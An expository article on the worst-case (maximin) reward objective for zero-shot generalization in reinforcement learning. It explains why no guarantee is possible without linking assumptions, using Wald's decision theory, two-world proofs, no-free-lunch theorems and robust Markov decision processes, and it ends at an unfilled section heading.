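# Worst-case reward across unseen domains in reinforcement learning, and why it cannot be guaranteed without assumptions

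## What the worst-case objective says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the world around the agent changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that reflects how useful the action was. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to find the sequences of actions that bring in the most reward over time. Such programs have mastered chess and Go and have controlled fusion reactors.

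Most of that learning happens in simulators. Jeen (2024) explains in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that an agent typically needs billions of interactions to learn a hard task, and collecting those in the physical world would take hundreds of years. Designers therefore train the agent under one set of conditions and use it under another, and even small mismatches between the two can make it fail. For example, a heating controller trained in a simulated apartment block may be used in an office tower. Performing well under the new conditions without further training is called zero-shot generalization.

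A policy will do better in some new conditions than in others, so "doing well" needs a definition. One demanding definition is the maximin objective, which is to find the policy whose worst result across all the conditions is as good as possible. The worst conditions may be ones the agent has never met, so no learning method can guarantee this result without a linking assumption, meaning a statement made in advance about how the unseen conditions may differ from the training conditions.

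### States, observations and policies

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent picks an action in the current state of the world, the world moves to a next state, and the agent receives a reward. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, not on earlier history. Specifying the process requires a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities (the dynamics), a reward function and a distribution over starting states. For the heating controller, the state would include the temperature of every room and the weather outside, the action would be a boiler setting, and the reward might rise with comfort and fall with fuel use.

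A real controller has a few sensors and no access to the full state, so it has to act on observations. The *partially observable* Markov decision process models this by adding an observation function, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

A policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The simplest policy uses only the latest observation. A better one, as Jeen notes, uses the whole history of observations and actions to estimate what the sensors miss. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) treats properties such as gravity and friction as a hidden context that stays fixed during an episode (one complete run of the task) and changes between episodes. Its agent infers the context from what happens after it acts. A policy with memory can therefore adapt to an unfamiliar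 world within a single run without changing its learned parameters, and this still counts as zero-shot.

### From one environment to the worst domain

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) defines the worst-case goal in a way that distinguishes new environments from new domains. An environment is one task instance, such as a maze layout or a building. A domain is a family of environments with its own dynamics, observations and rewards, and a probability distribution over its environments. Formally, each domain is a partially observable Markov decision process. All domains share the same sets of possible actions and observations, so the same policy can run in each of them, but their states may differ.

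Domains can differ in any of their parts. Two of Jeen's examples use a thermostat. Changing the target temperature from 22 to 18 degrees changes the rewards, while moving the controller from a residential building to an office changes the dynamics. In Sonar and colleagues' running example, a robot must use a key whose colour varies, and only the observations change.

The agent learns from the training domains, D_tr. The people who deploy it care about a larger set, D_all, which contains D_tr and other domains besides. The objective then has three layers:

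- R_e(π) is the expected total reward when policy π runs in environment e.
- R^d(π) is the average of R_e(π) over the environments of domain d, each weighted by its probability in that domain.
- R^all(π) is the smallest value of R^d(π) for any domain d in D_all.

The last of these is the worst-case reward, and the maximin objective is to choose the π that makes it as large as possible.

A high worst-case reward guarantees a high average reward in every domain, but not a high reward in every building or on every run, because only the top layer of the objective is a worst case and the two below it are averages. Suppose a domain has 100 equally likely buildings, and the controller earns 1 in 99 of them and 0 in the last, where the pipes freeze. R^d is then 0.99, and if every other domain scores at least 0.99, the worst-case reward is also 0.99. Similarly, within one building, a controller that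 earns 1 on nine runs out of ten and 0 on the tenth has the same R_e as one that earns 0.9 on every run.

The worst-case reward therefore depends on how the domains are defined. If the building where the policy scores 0 is treated as its own domain, the worst-case reward drops from 0.99 to 0, though neither the policy nor the buildings have changed. Merging domains can only raise the worst-case reward or leave it unchanged, because the average of a group is never below its lowest member. Anyone who reports a worst-case figure has to decide what counts as one domain, and that decision can affect the figure more than the learning algorithm does.

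If D_all contains a domain so hard that no policy can earn more than 0.05 in it, then no policy has a worst-case reward above 0.05, and performance in the other domains has almost no effect on the objective. This is one reason some researchers prefer to minimize the largest regret, where regret is a policy's shortfall in reward against the best policy for the same domain.

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same objective for contextual bandits, a simpler class of problems in which the agent sees some features, acts once and collects a reward, with no later states. It defines the "robust policy value" as the lowest expected reward over a set of environments, where "environment" corresponds to "domain" as defined above. (Strictly, this is an infimum, the greatest lower bound, because an infinite set may have no single worst member.) One application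 is drug dosing, where the features describe a patient, the action is the dose, and the domain is the continent on which doctors collected the data. The worst case matters here because a dosing rule with a good worldwide average may still do badly for patients on one continent.

Research on zero-shot generalization does not always use a worst-case objective. The world-model paper just discussed describes its test conditions by a probability distribution over contexts, which suggests averaging performance over those contexts. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the problem through a set of training contexts and a set of testing contexts. It also discusses the generalization gap, which is the difference between training and testing performance. The gap is useful for comparing how much performance different algorithms lose in new conditions, but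 it would be a poor objective because a policy that gets zero reward in every context has a gap of zero.

### Two policies and a third domain

An example with invented numbers shows how these measures differ. Policies A and B have both run in two training domains. D_all contains those two domains and a third in which neither policy has run.

| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Training mean | Training minimum | Unseen domain | Minimum over all three |
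|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Policy B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A has a slightly higher mean reward than B across the training domains, but B has a much higher minimum. B collapses in the unseen domain and A does not, so A has the higher minimum across all three domains. A cautious designer who chose B for its training minimum would therefore get the lower worst-case reward.

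The designer's arithmetic was fine. What failed was the step from one minimum to another. Adding a number to a list can lower the minimum of the list or leave it where it was, but can never raise it. So for every policy

R^all(π) ≤ the minimum of R^d(π) over D_tr.

The training minimum is an upper bound on the worst-case reward, but a guarantee would need a lower bound. B's training minimum of 0.55 meant that its worst-case reward could be anywhere from 0.55 down to the lowest reward the task allows.

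An upper limit is still useful because it can rule out a policy. If a hospital requires a worst-case reward of at least 0.40, the training figures are enough to reject A, whatever the unseen domains look like. They are not enough on their own to approve B, because its reward could still fall below 0.40 in an unseen domain.

In practice, even the upper limit is an estimate. Sonar and colleagues give the agent a finite number of environments from each training domain, so nobody observes R^d directly. With the 100 buildings above, 30 independent random draws miss the one with the frozen pipes about 74% of the time, and the designer then records 1.00 for a domain whose true value is 0.99. A gap that small hardly matters, and more sampling from the same domain would close it, but more sampling from domains 1 and 2 would not show how the agent performs in domain 3.

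### Wald's game against Nature

Choosing by the worst case is much older than reinforcement learning. According to *Abraham Wald*, the University of St Andrews' online biography of the statistician, Wald published a paper in 1939 that treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one general decision problem and defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules. Minimax is the maximin rule stated in terms of losses instead of rewards.

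*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) presents the mature theory. In one example, a buyer must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods after inspecting a sample, without knowing what proportion is defective. A decision function specifies how to sample and what to decide after each possible result. Its risk is the expected loss, including the cost of sampling, and depends on the true state of affairs, here the unknown proportion. If the buyer knew how often each proportion occurs, Wald would advise minimizing the average risk. Often these frequencies are unknown or don't exist, and Wald thought that it then seems reasonable in general to minimize the largest risk.

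Wald also interpreted the problem as a game between two players. The experimenter chooses the decision function, Nature chooses the truth, and neither sees the other's choice. Because Nature's choice is unknown, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted to do harm, though he did not believe that it does.

In reinforcement learning, the policy takes the place of the decision function, the domain takes the place of the truth, and low reward takes the place of high risk. Players in such games may also randomize, an option the table left out. For example, the agent could choose at random at the start of each episode, running A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7. This mixture earns 0.85 in the first domain and about 0.37 in each of the other two, so its minimum is higher than both A's 0.30 and B's 0.05.

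Wald proved, under fairly weak conditions, that a minimax solution is also the best solution on average for some set of probabilities, called the least favorable one. The worst-case objective is therefore a kind of average over domains, using the weights that make the best achievable average lowest. In the example, those weights are 9/14 on the second training domain, 5/14 on the unseen domain and 0 on the first training domain. A and B then both average 0.37, and no mixture of them does better.

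But finding 5/7 required knowing the column for the unseen domain. On the two training columns alone, the best mixture is B all the time, which is the worst mixture once the third domain is included. This difficulty does not arise in the same form in Wald's theory, because the problem's statement includes the class of possible truths. His buyer does not know the proportion of defective goods, but does know that it is a proportion and how the chance of each sample depends on it. A designer who writes "D_all" names a set without describing it, and so lacks the known list of possibilities that the maximin rule requires.

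### How the goal can fail

A policy can do badly in a new domain for three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. The score alone is not enough to tell which reason applies.

There may be no policy that does well in every domain. For example, an agent might have to make a single move in one of two domains that look identical to it. In one, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability p has an expected reward of p in the first domain and 1 − p in the second. The maximin solution is therefore p = 0.5, which guarantees an expected reward of only 0.5. Complete knowledge of both domains would not raise this minimum, but a sensor that told them apart would, and so would a second move if the agent could remember the reward from the first.

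A good policy may also exist without the training data revealing it. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example in which a hidden variable affects the reward, and the agent sees a feature that rises with that variable in training. The agent learns to choose its action by that feature. In a new domain the correlation has the opposite sign, so the learned policy picks the harmful action. A policy that ignored this feature and relied on another, whose relation to the reward stays the same across domains, would have been safe. But the misleading feature is informative in the training domain, so the safe policy earns less reward there, and choosing between the two policies by training reward would select the wrong one.

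*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) gives a milder example, in which an agent has to find the otters in a zoo. The agent can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, or it can peek through the windows of the buildings, which always works less well in those zoos. In new zoos, peeking is better if map reading succeeds less than 95% of the time. A designer could discover this by holding back some of the training zoos and testing on them, provided that the new zoos come from the same source as the old ones. With the reversed correlation, testing on held-back data from the training domain would not reveal the problem.

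The last explanation is that learning a good policy can take more data than anyone can collect. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (2022) cites earlier findings that the best solution for a target environment can be statistically intractable to find without additional assumptions. That standard is stricter than maximin, since it compares the agent with the best policy for the particular environment it is in, but the obstacle is general. For example, a keypad that opens after 50 correct presses of two buttons, with no hint before the end, has about 1.1 quadrillion possible codes. A simulator that tried a million codes per second would need about 36 years to try them all, and ten more presses would raise that to more than 36,000 years. An agent with unlimited tries would certainly open the keypad. Additional structure, such as a click after each correct press, would cut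 the search to at most two tries per position.

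## Proofs that training data alone cannot settle the matter

Several of the papers already introduced state that the training domains are not enough, but none of them proves it at that point. After defining the worst-case objective, Sonar and colleagues write that without assumptions relating D_tr to D_all, finding a policy that performs well across D_all "may be impossible". Saengkyongam and colleagues write more firmly that solving the maximin problem is "impossible without further assumptions" if the agent does not observe all the environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls formal guarantees "almost certainly impossible" without additional structure, but adds "we do not prove this". A proof takes only a few lines and shows what a guarantee would need.

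### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose the heating controller operates a motorized valve in each building and can read its model code. Some models open when powered, and others open when unpowered. All the training buildings have valves with code A or B, and the controller learns to operate both perfectly. D_all also contains a domain of buildings with code C. The controller makes a single decision there. Action 1 powers the valve, action 2 leaves it unpowered, and the reward is 1 if the valve opens and 0 if it stays shut.

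The proof uses two possible worlds. In World 1, code C valves open when powered, so action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns 0. In World 2, these rewards are reversed. The worlds are otherwise identical, including all their training domains.

1. A learning method turns training data into a policy, perhaps with the help of random numbers. Since the training domains are the same in both worlds, any given data set is equally likely in both, and so is any given policy.
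2. Let q be the probability that the trained policy takes action 1 when it sees code C, averaged over the luck of training. This q is the same in both worlds.
3. The method's expected reward in the unseen domain is q in World 1 and 1 − q in World 2. The two add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less.
4. A policy's worst-case reward cannot exceed its reward in any single domain. In at least one of the worlds, then, the method's expected worst-case reward is at most 1/2.
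5. Each world nevertheless has a policy with a worst-case reward of 1, namely the one that handles A and B as before and takes the right action for C.

No method can therefore guarantee a result within less than 1/2 of the best achievable worst-case reward in both worlds.

This argument does not depend on the amount of training data, the computing power, or the type of algorithm. Even a perfect description of the training domains would not help the designer. More training domains would help only if they revealed something about code C.

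Training data alone cannot guarantee even that the method will *probably* find a good policy. Some training runs may produce a policy that favors action 1 and others one that favors action 2. But in at least one of the two worlds, half or more of the runs produce a policy that earns 1/2 or less in the unseen domain.

The unfamiliar code simplifies the proof, but the difficulty remains without it. This matters for the setting of Saengkyongam and colleagues, which assumes that every environment covers the same range of features, so nothing the agent sees is entirely new. Suppose that all valves have code A and that powering them opens them in training. In the first world, this is true in every domain. In the second, D_all also contains a domain where powering a code A valve shuts it. A controller that powers the valve with probability p has a worst-case reward of p in the first world, where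 the best possible is 1. In the second world, its worst-case reward is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where the best possible is 1/2. The larger of the two shortfalls is smallest at p = 3/4, where it is still 1/4. A controller that always does what worked in training achieves the best possible worst-case reward in the first world but gets 0 in the second.

### More actions and longer tasks

The bound gets worse as the number of actions grows. Suppose there are A actions and A possible worlds, and a different action earns a reward of 1 in each world while the others earn 0. The learner's probabilities for the A actions add up to 1, so some action has probability at most 1/A. In the world where that action earns the reward, the learner's expected reward is at most 1/A.

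Now suppose the task lasts H steps and gives a reward of 1 only if every action is correct, with no hints along the way. The agent gets only one attempt, unlike the agent at the keypad in the previous section, which could keep trying codes. There are A^H action sequences, each correct in exactly one world. By the same reasoning, the learner earns at most A^(−H) in some world. With 4 actions and 5 steps, that is 1/1024, or about 0.001, even though each of the 1,024 worlds has a policy that earns 1.

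The loss also depends on the penalty for a mistake. If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns −99, because a shut valve bursts the pipes, then any learner's expected reward is −49 or less in at least one of the two original worlds.

An agent that falls back on a cautious action when it sees an unfamiliar code still relies on an assumption about the unseen domain. Suppose a third action calls a technician and earns 0.6. If it earns 0.6 in both worlds, the controller can guarantee 0.6 in the unseen domain by always choosing it. But the training data cannot establish that calling a technician will still work in a new kind of building. The designer has to know this from another source, which makes it a linking assumption, though a much milder one than knowing how the valve works.

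### When a coin flip is the right answer

In the valve example, D_all contains only one kind of code C valve, and the designer does not know which. If it contained both kinds, as separate domains with the same code, the problem would be the left-or-right choice from the previous section, where no policy can guarantee more than 1/2.

| Code C domains in D_all | Best possible worst-case reward | Worst-case reward of a coin flip | Shortfall |
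|---|---|---|---|
| Only valves that open when powered | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only valves that open when unpowered | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both, as two domains | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The coin flip earns the same reward in every row, but it solves the maximin problem only in the last. In the first two rows, a policy that used one fact about the valve would earn twice as much.

A designer who does not know which world is the real one could therefore put both kinds of valve into D_all. The problem then has a solution, and the guarantee of 1/2 holds in either world, but the target is lower and falls further with every possibility the designer adds. If D_all contains all 1,024 sequences from the longer task, the best policy picks a sequence at random, and its worst-case reward is 1/1024.

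*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* contains a hardness result, Proposition 3.2, that is easy to confuse with the two-world proof. Its construction has M tasks, each with one state and one decision. In task i, action i earns 1 and every other action earns 0. The agent faces task i with probability p_i and cannot tell which task it is in. A policy that chooses action i with probability q_i has an average reward equal to the sum of p_i × q_i, which is at most the largest p_i. The best policy for each task would earn 1, so the average shortfall is at least

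1 − max p_i.

If all M tasks are equally likely, the agent loses at least (M − 1)/M on average compared with an agent that knows its task. With ten tasks, the average loss is at least 0.9.

The bound holds even if the agent knows all M tasks and their probabilities, because the tasks look alike to it. The proposition is therefore closer to the coin-flip case than to the two worlds. It also concerns regret averaged over tasks, and the policy with the best average reward may not have the best minimum. With three tasks of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, always choosing the first action gives the highest average reward, 0.5, but a minimum of 0. Choosing all three actions equally often makes both the average and the minimum 1/3. If the first task has probability 0.99, always choosing its action reduces the average shortfall to 0.01, but the minimum is still 0.

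For tasks where a large regret is intolerable and the agent cannot practice after deployment, the paper concludes that finding a training environment close to the target is more important than training on a diverse set. This is reasonable advice, but following it requires knowing which environments are close, which is again a linking assumption. The paper itself turns to a less demanding goal, the best average reward, and proves a guarantee for it.

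### What changes if the agent can try again

In the two-world proof, the agent gets no feedback from the unseen domain before it chooses. By contrast, transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning usually allow the agent several episodes under the test conditions, as Jeen points out.

Even a little feedback can remove the difficulty. Suppose the controller operates the same code C valve on 100 mornings and can see each time whether the valve opened. It powers the valve on the first morning and switches to the other action if that fails. In either world, it fails at most once and earns at least 99 out of 100. This requires the valve to work the same way every morning, the controller to see the result, and the first failure not to burst the pipes.

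Within a single episode, a zero-shot policy with memory can use feedback in the same way. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) tested this with pictures of clothing. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its label until it is right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. On new pictures, an agent trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step. Two variants did equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

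During standard training, the agent had no reason to prepare a second guess, because it could learn the right label for every training picture. Ghosh and colleagues explain this by treating uncertainty about new situations as a hidden part of the state. The picture may fully determine the label, but an agent with limited training data does not know the rule that connects them. It is therefore like an agent with a missing sensor, and its best policy usually needs memory.

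If the agent has no memory, the best policy may have to be random. In the labeling task, it should guess each label with probability proportional to the square root of its confidence in that label. An agent that is 90% confident in "shirt" and 10% confident in "coat" should guess "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25% of the time, which leads to 0.6 wrong guesses on average. If it always guessed "shirt", it would get stuck in one episode out of ten. An agent with memory would try "shirt" first and then "coat", and average 0.1 wrong guesses. These policies are optimal on average over the agent's beliefs, but can still do poorly in the worst case if those beliefs are badly wrong.

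Retrying helps much less when there are many possibilities and failures reveal little. In the task with 4 actions and 5 steps, an agent that tries the sequences in random order needs 512.5 attempts on average to find the right one. This raises the question of how much training in other domains could shorten the search.

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* shows that perfect knowledge of the task distribution reduces long-run regret by at most a factor of 16. Its Theorem 4.1 concerns total regret over K test episodes in the same unknown task. The proof uses bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards between 0 and 1. It compares an agent given only K with one that is also given the exact probability distribution from which the task comes, which is the most that training on other tasks could teach it. As K grows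 without limit, the informed agent's regret is still at least 1/16 of the uninformed agent's.

This is because training provides a fixed amount of knowledge, while the agent's own experience of the task keeps growing. If K = 1, an agent without prior knowledge can only guess, but after a million episodes it has learned nearly everything relevant for itself. The number 16 comes from the method of proof, and the paper conjectures that the true constant could be arbitrarily close to 1, in which case the long-run saving would almost disappear.

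The theorem applies only to distributions that give some probability density to every combination of average rewards, so it covers prior knowledge that makes some tasks more likely than others but not knowledge that rules tasks out. It also leaves open how much training helps when K is fixed. For that case, the same paper proposes an algorithm that uses training to collect a small set of policies, including a good one for nearly every sampled task, and records each policy's expected reward. After deployment, the algorithm runs the policy with the highest expected reward and discards it if the actual rewards do not match.

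Its regret grows roughly with the square root of C × K, where C is the number of tasks needed to cover almost all of the probability. Without training, the usual bound grows with the square root of S × A × H × K, where S is the number of states. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 50 steps and 20 tasks, the bound with training is about 158 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The improvement depends on the test task coming from the same distribution as the training tasks. A controller that had sampled only buildings with codes A and B might have no suitable policy for code C in its collection.

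### The no-free-lunch theorems

The best-known results of this kind come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples to predict the labels of new ones. David Wolpert published the first of these "no-free-lunch" theorems in the 1990s. His paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) summarizes them as showing that all algorithms perform equally well under a uniform distribution over problems. The theorems count only errors on inputs outside the training set, since otherwise an algorithm could do better by memorizing the examples.

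Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with an example in which a learner predicts each morning for three days whether its oatmeal will be tasty, using only its experience on earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible learning algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all 8 histories are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error rate of 1/2.

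The valve example is a small case of this. If both worlds are equally likely, a controller that powers the valve with probability q has an average reward of (q + 1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. The worst-case argument does not require the worlds to be equally likely, and learners can still differ in their worst-case reward. A controller that flips a coin has an expected reward of 1/2 in both worlds, while one that always powers the valve earns 0 in one of them.

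Wolpert notes that two algorithms with equal averages can still differ on individual problems. In the version with four actions and four worlds, always taking action 1 beats a random choice by 3/4 in one world and loses to it by 1/4 in each of the other three. The averages are the same, but only the fixed action's expected reward depends on the world, so a designer who cares about the worst case has a clear reason to prefer the random choice.

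The uniform distribution is the most disputed part of the theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an earlier criticism that it describes a universe in which learning is impossible, because every new label remains a fifty-fifty guess however many examples the learner has seen. It is therefore unsurprising that no algorithm learns better than another. Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and does not claim that the world follows it. In his view, anyone who prefers one algorithm has to argue for a distribution that favors it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this misplaces the burden of proof, because Wolpert has not justified assigning probabilities to possible worlds at all.

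This dispute does not need to be settled for the maximin objective. Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a weaker statement that needs no distribution over problems: for every algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it performs badly and another such algorithm performs well. They cite a textbook theorem by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David as one example. For any learner that sees no more than half of the possible inputs, there is a problem on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner would make no errors. The two-world proof has the same form, with worst-case reward in place of prediction error. Wolpert describes a similar pair of worlds in his discussion of science, where two universes yield the same experimental data, so scientists cannot use those data to tell which one they live in.

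Wolpert's best-known example compares cross-validation, which tests several candidates on held-back data and picks the best, with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst. Averaged uniformly over all problems, the two do equally well on unseen inputs. Hardly anyone would choose anti-cross-validation in practice, but Wolpert argues that this preference rests on an assumption about which problems occur, and that nobody has managed to state the assumption formally. A designer who selects a policy by its results in held-back training domains relies on a similar assumption about the domains the policy will meet later.

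### Are such worlds contrived?

These proofs could be correct and still matter little in practice, since reversed rewards and secret action sequences seem contrived. The *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* itself calls problems in which generalization is entirely impossible "pathological". *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, supports a similar doubt about optimization, the search for the best input to a function. When all functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms have the same average performance only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the outputs of any function in the set among its inputs always gives another function in the set. Igel and Toussaint report that very few sets have this property and that the problems people want to solve in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

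This is a good argument against the claim that all algorithms are equal in practice, but a much weaker one against the two-world proof, which does not need such symmetry. However orderly the set of possible worlds is, the bound still applies if the set contains one pair that agree on the training domains and reward opposite actions in an unseen one. Ordinary equipment can produce such a pair. Heating suppliers sell both valves that open when powered and valves that close when powered, and a controller trained only on other models cannot deduce a new model's type from that experience.

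A worst-case guarantee does not depend on how likely the reversed world is, although a designer interested in average reward could disregard that world if it is very unlikely. To promise more than 1/2 for code C, a designer has to exclude one of the two worlds, and the proof shows that the training data cannot do this. The designer may have excellent grounds for excluding one, such as the manufacturer's manual, a law of physics or a rule that the company installs only one type of valve. Each of these comes from outside the training domains, and relying on it means making a linking assumption.

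Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that restricts the possibilities, and that such an algorithm can fairly be expected to do as well as possible relative to its model. On this view, an impossibility proof for methods that use only data is no reason to give up on learning. For the maximin objective, the second input would be a description of how the unseen domains may differ from the training domains. Saengkyongam and colleagues describe these differences in terms of causes and effects and prove that a particular kind of policy is then optimal in the worst case. Sonar and colleagues require their training domains to differ in ways that leave the best actions unchanged, but they leave rigorous guarantees for new domains to future work.

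## Lower bounds for domains that resemble each other

The most natural linking assumption is that the unseen domains resemble the training domains. But several sensible definitions of "resemble" are too weak to guarantee that a good policy will carry over, even after the designer has ruled out reversed valves and secret codes. Under some definitions, a policy that works in every domain exists but would take years of computing to find. Under others, the training data lack information that the agent needs.

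### Similar rewards, similar dynamics and a shared policy

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, study agents that must do well in many domains with the same states and actions. Each domain is a single Markov decision process, and the agent sees its full state. Their first condition, Weak Proximity, has two parts:

- For every state and action, the rewards in any two domains differ by at most ξ_r, and the next-state probabilities differ by at most ξ_tr in total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.
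- One policy earns within α of the best possible reward in every domain, when it begins at the usual starting state.

The second part guarantees that a single policy is good everywhere, so the agent only has to find it. In the valve example there was no such policy, because the two worlds required opposite actions. If the differences between domains are much smaller than 1/H, where H is the number of steps, finding the policy is easy, because a classical result called the simulation lemma implies that a solution to any one domain works in all of them. Malik and colleagues prove that once the differences are of order 1/H, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with H.

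In the construction, the agent goes left or right at every step, so its possible routes form a tree. Halfway down, the tree has split into 2^(H/2 − 1) branches. One branch contains a route that earns a total of 1 in every domain. Each other branch also contains a route that earns 1, but its position depends on the domain, and no two domains share it. The reward on these routes is spread in small amounts over their lower part, so the rewards in two domains differ by at most one such amount at any step.

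For a task of 100 steps, one version of the construction has about 563 trillion branches and installments of about 0.034. An agent can easily solve a single domain by picking any branch, checking at most 2 million states to find where the installments begin, and following them down. But the route it finds almost certainly lies in an ordinary branch, where a route's average reward over the domains is at most 2/H, or 0.02.

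The problem remains hard even with a simulator that lets the agent start in any state and draw new domains freely. Two domains are enough to recognize the special route, since no other route wins in both. But the agent first has to find the right branch, and exploring a wrong one gives no clue to where the right one is. The features that describe each state don't help either, because Malik and colleagues choose them without reference to the rewards.

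Their theorem gives a lower bound on the order of 2^H queries for two actions and enough features. The tree itself supports a smaller exponent. In any one domain, all the ordinary branches have the same layout, so an agent that knew the construction could test each branch with one query, for a total of about 2^(H/2) queries, which is still exponential. At a million queries per second, a 100-step task would take about nine years on average, and a 120-step task about 9,000 years.

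The same bound holds if the rewards are identical and only the dynamics differ. Here, the lower half of each route is a corridor, and in a losing corridor the agent drops out with probability 10/H at every step. For a long task this is a small difference per step, but over H/2 steps the agent has less than a 1% chance of reaching the reward.

Letting the agent practice in the test domain changes little. The agent can always solve that domain from scratch, but Malik and colleagues show that to solve it substantially faster than that, it must already have made an exponential number of queries in training.

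### From the average to the minimum

The theorem bounds how hard it is to find, with probability at least 1/2, a policy whose average reward over the domains is within 1/4 of the best. The maximin objective is to maximize the minimum reward rather than the average, so applying the bound to it takes an extra step.

Suppose one policy is optimal in every domain and earns the same reward v in each. Then the best average and the best minimum are both v. A policy's average is never below its minimum, so any policy whose minimum is within 1/4 of v also has an average within 1/4 of v. A fast method for the maximin problem would therefore also solve the average problem quickly, which the theorem rules out.

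This argument can fail if the optimal rewards differ. For example, adding one very unlikely domain in which every policy earns 0 would leave the average problem about as hard as before but make the maximin problem trivial.

The tree meets the condition because the special route earns 1 in every domain and no route earns more than 1. The exponential bound therefore applies to worst-case reward as well, even though the agent is allowed to train in every domain on which it will be judged. Enough training would solve the problem, as it would with the 50-press keypad but not in the two-world proof.

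### One policy that is good from every state

Strong Proximity requires one policy that is near-optimal in every domain from every state, not only the starting one. The tree violates this condition because an agent placed at the top of an ordinary branch would need a different route in each domain.

Malik and colleagues prove that a simple method works if Strong Proximity holds and all domains share the same deterministic transitions. The method builds a sequence of actions one step at a time. At each step, it samples domains and tries every action in each. It scores each action by adding the immediate reward to an estimate of the most reward the agent could still collect from the next state, then keeps the action with the highest average score across the sampled domains.

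On the tree, this method could not choose between the two actions at the first step, because winning routes lie below both in every domain and so both score 1. The agent can achieve these scores only if it later chooses the route that suits its domain, which no single policy can do without knowing the domain. The scores are meaningful under Strong Proximity because one policy can then earn close to the estimated amount in all the domains.

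The method needs (H²/ε²) × log(2HA/δ) sampled domains per step, where A is the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average reward is then within ε + 3αH + 3βH of the best, where β is the error in the estimates of future reward. For 50 steps, four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.2 million domains per step. The shared policy must also be very close to optimal. If α = 0.01, the term 3αH is 1.5, which is more than the largest possible reward, so the guarantee is vacuous.

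This guarantee is harder to extend to the minimum than the lower bound was. Even if the shared policy is exactly optimal, an average loss of ε allows a loss of up to ε/p in a domain with probability p. With ten equally likely domains and ε = 0.01, no domain loses more than 0.1. A domain that never occurs in training has p = 0, so the average does not limit the loss there. Strong Proximity can still give a guarantee for such a domain if α = 0, the condition holds there too, and some training domain has only one best action in each state. That action must then be the best one in every domain.

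Malik and colleagues call their positive result a toy setting. They suggest that the necessary and sufficient condition lies somewhere between Weak and Strong Proximity.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Many designers have only one training domain and a rough idea of how much real conditions may differ from it. A *robust* Markov decision process makes that idea precise by combining an ordinary Markov decision process, called the nominal one, with an uncertainty set of transition probabilities around it. Each choice of probabilities from the set defines a domain, and the robust value of a policy is its worst-case reward over all these domains.

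Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, mainly study sets that contain all next-state probabilities within total variation distance ρ of the nominal ones. The set is "rectangular", which means that the least favorable probabilities for one state and action place no restriction on those for another. If the designer knows the nominal probabilities and ρ, a recursion finds the best robust policy. It starts after the last step, where the future value V_{H+1} is 0, and works backward:

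Q_h(s, a) = R_h(s, a) + min over P in the set of Σ P(s′) × V_{h+1}(s′)

V_h(s) = max over a of Q_h(s, a)

Here R_h is the reward at step h, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Without the minimum, this would be the standard recursion for a single domain. For sets based on total variation, the minimum is easy to find by moving probability ρ from the best next states to the worst state. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 4 with probability 0.1, and the worst state is worth 0. With ρ = 0.1, the expected future value falls from 9.4 to 8.4.

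A rectangular set also includes combinations of bad luck that no real building would show, so the robust value may be lower than the worst-case reward over realistic domains. But Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* that without rectangularity the problem can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

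### A state that training never reaches

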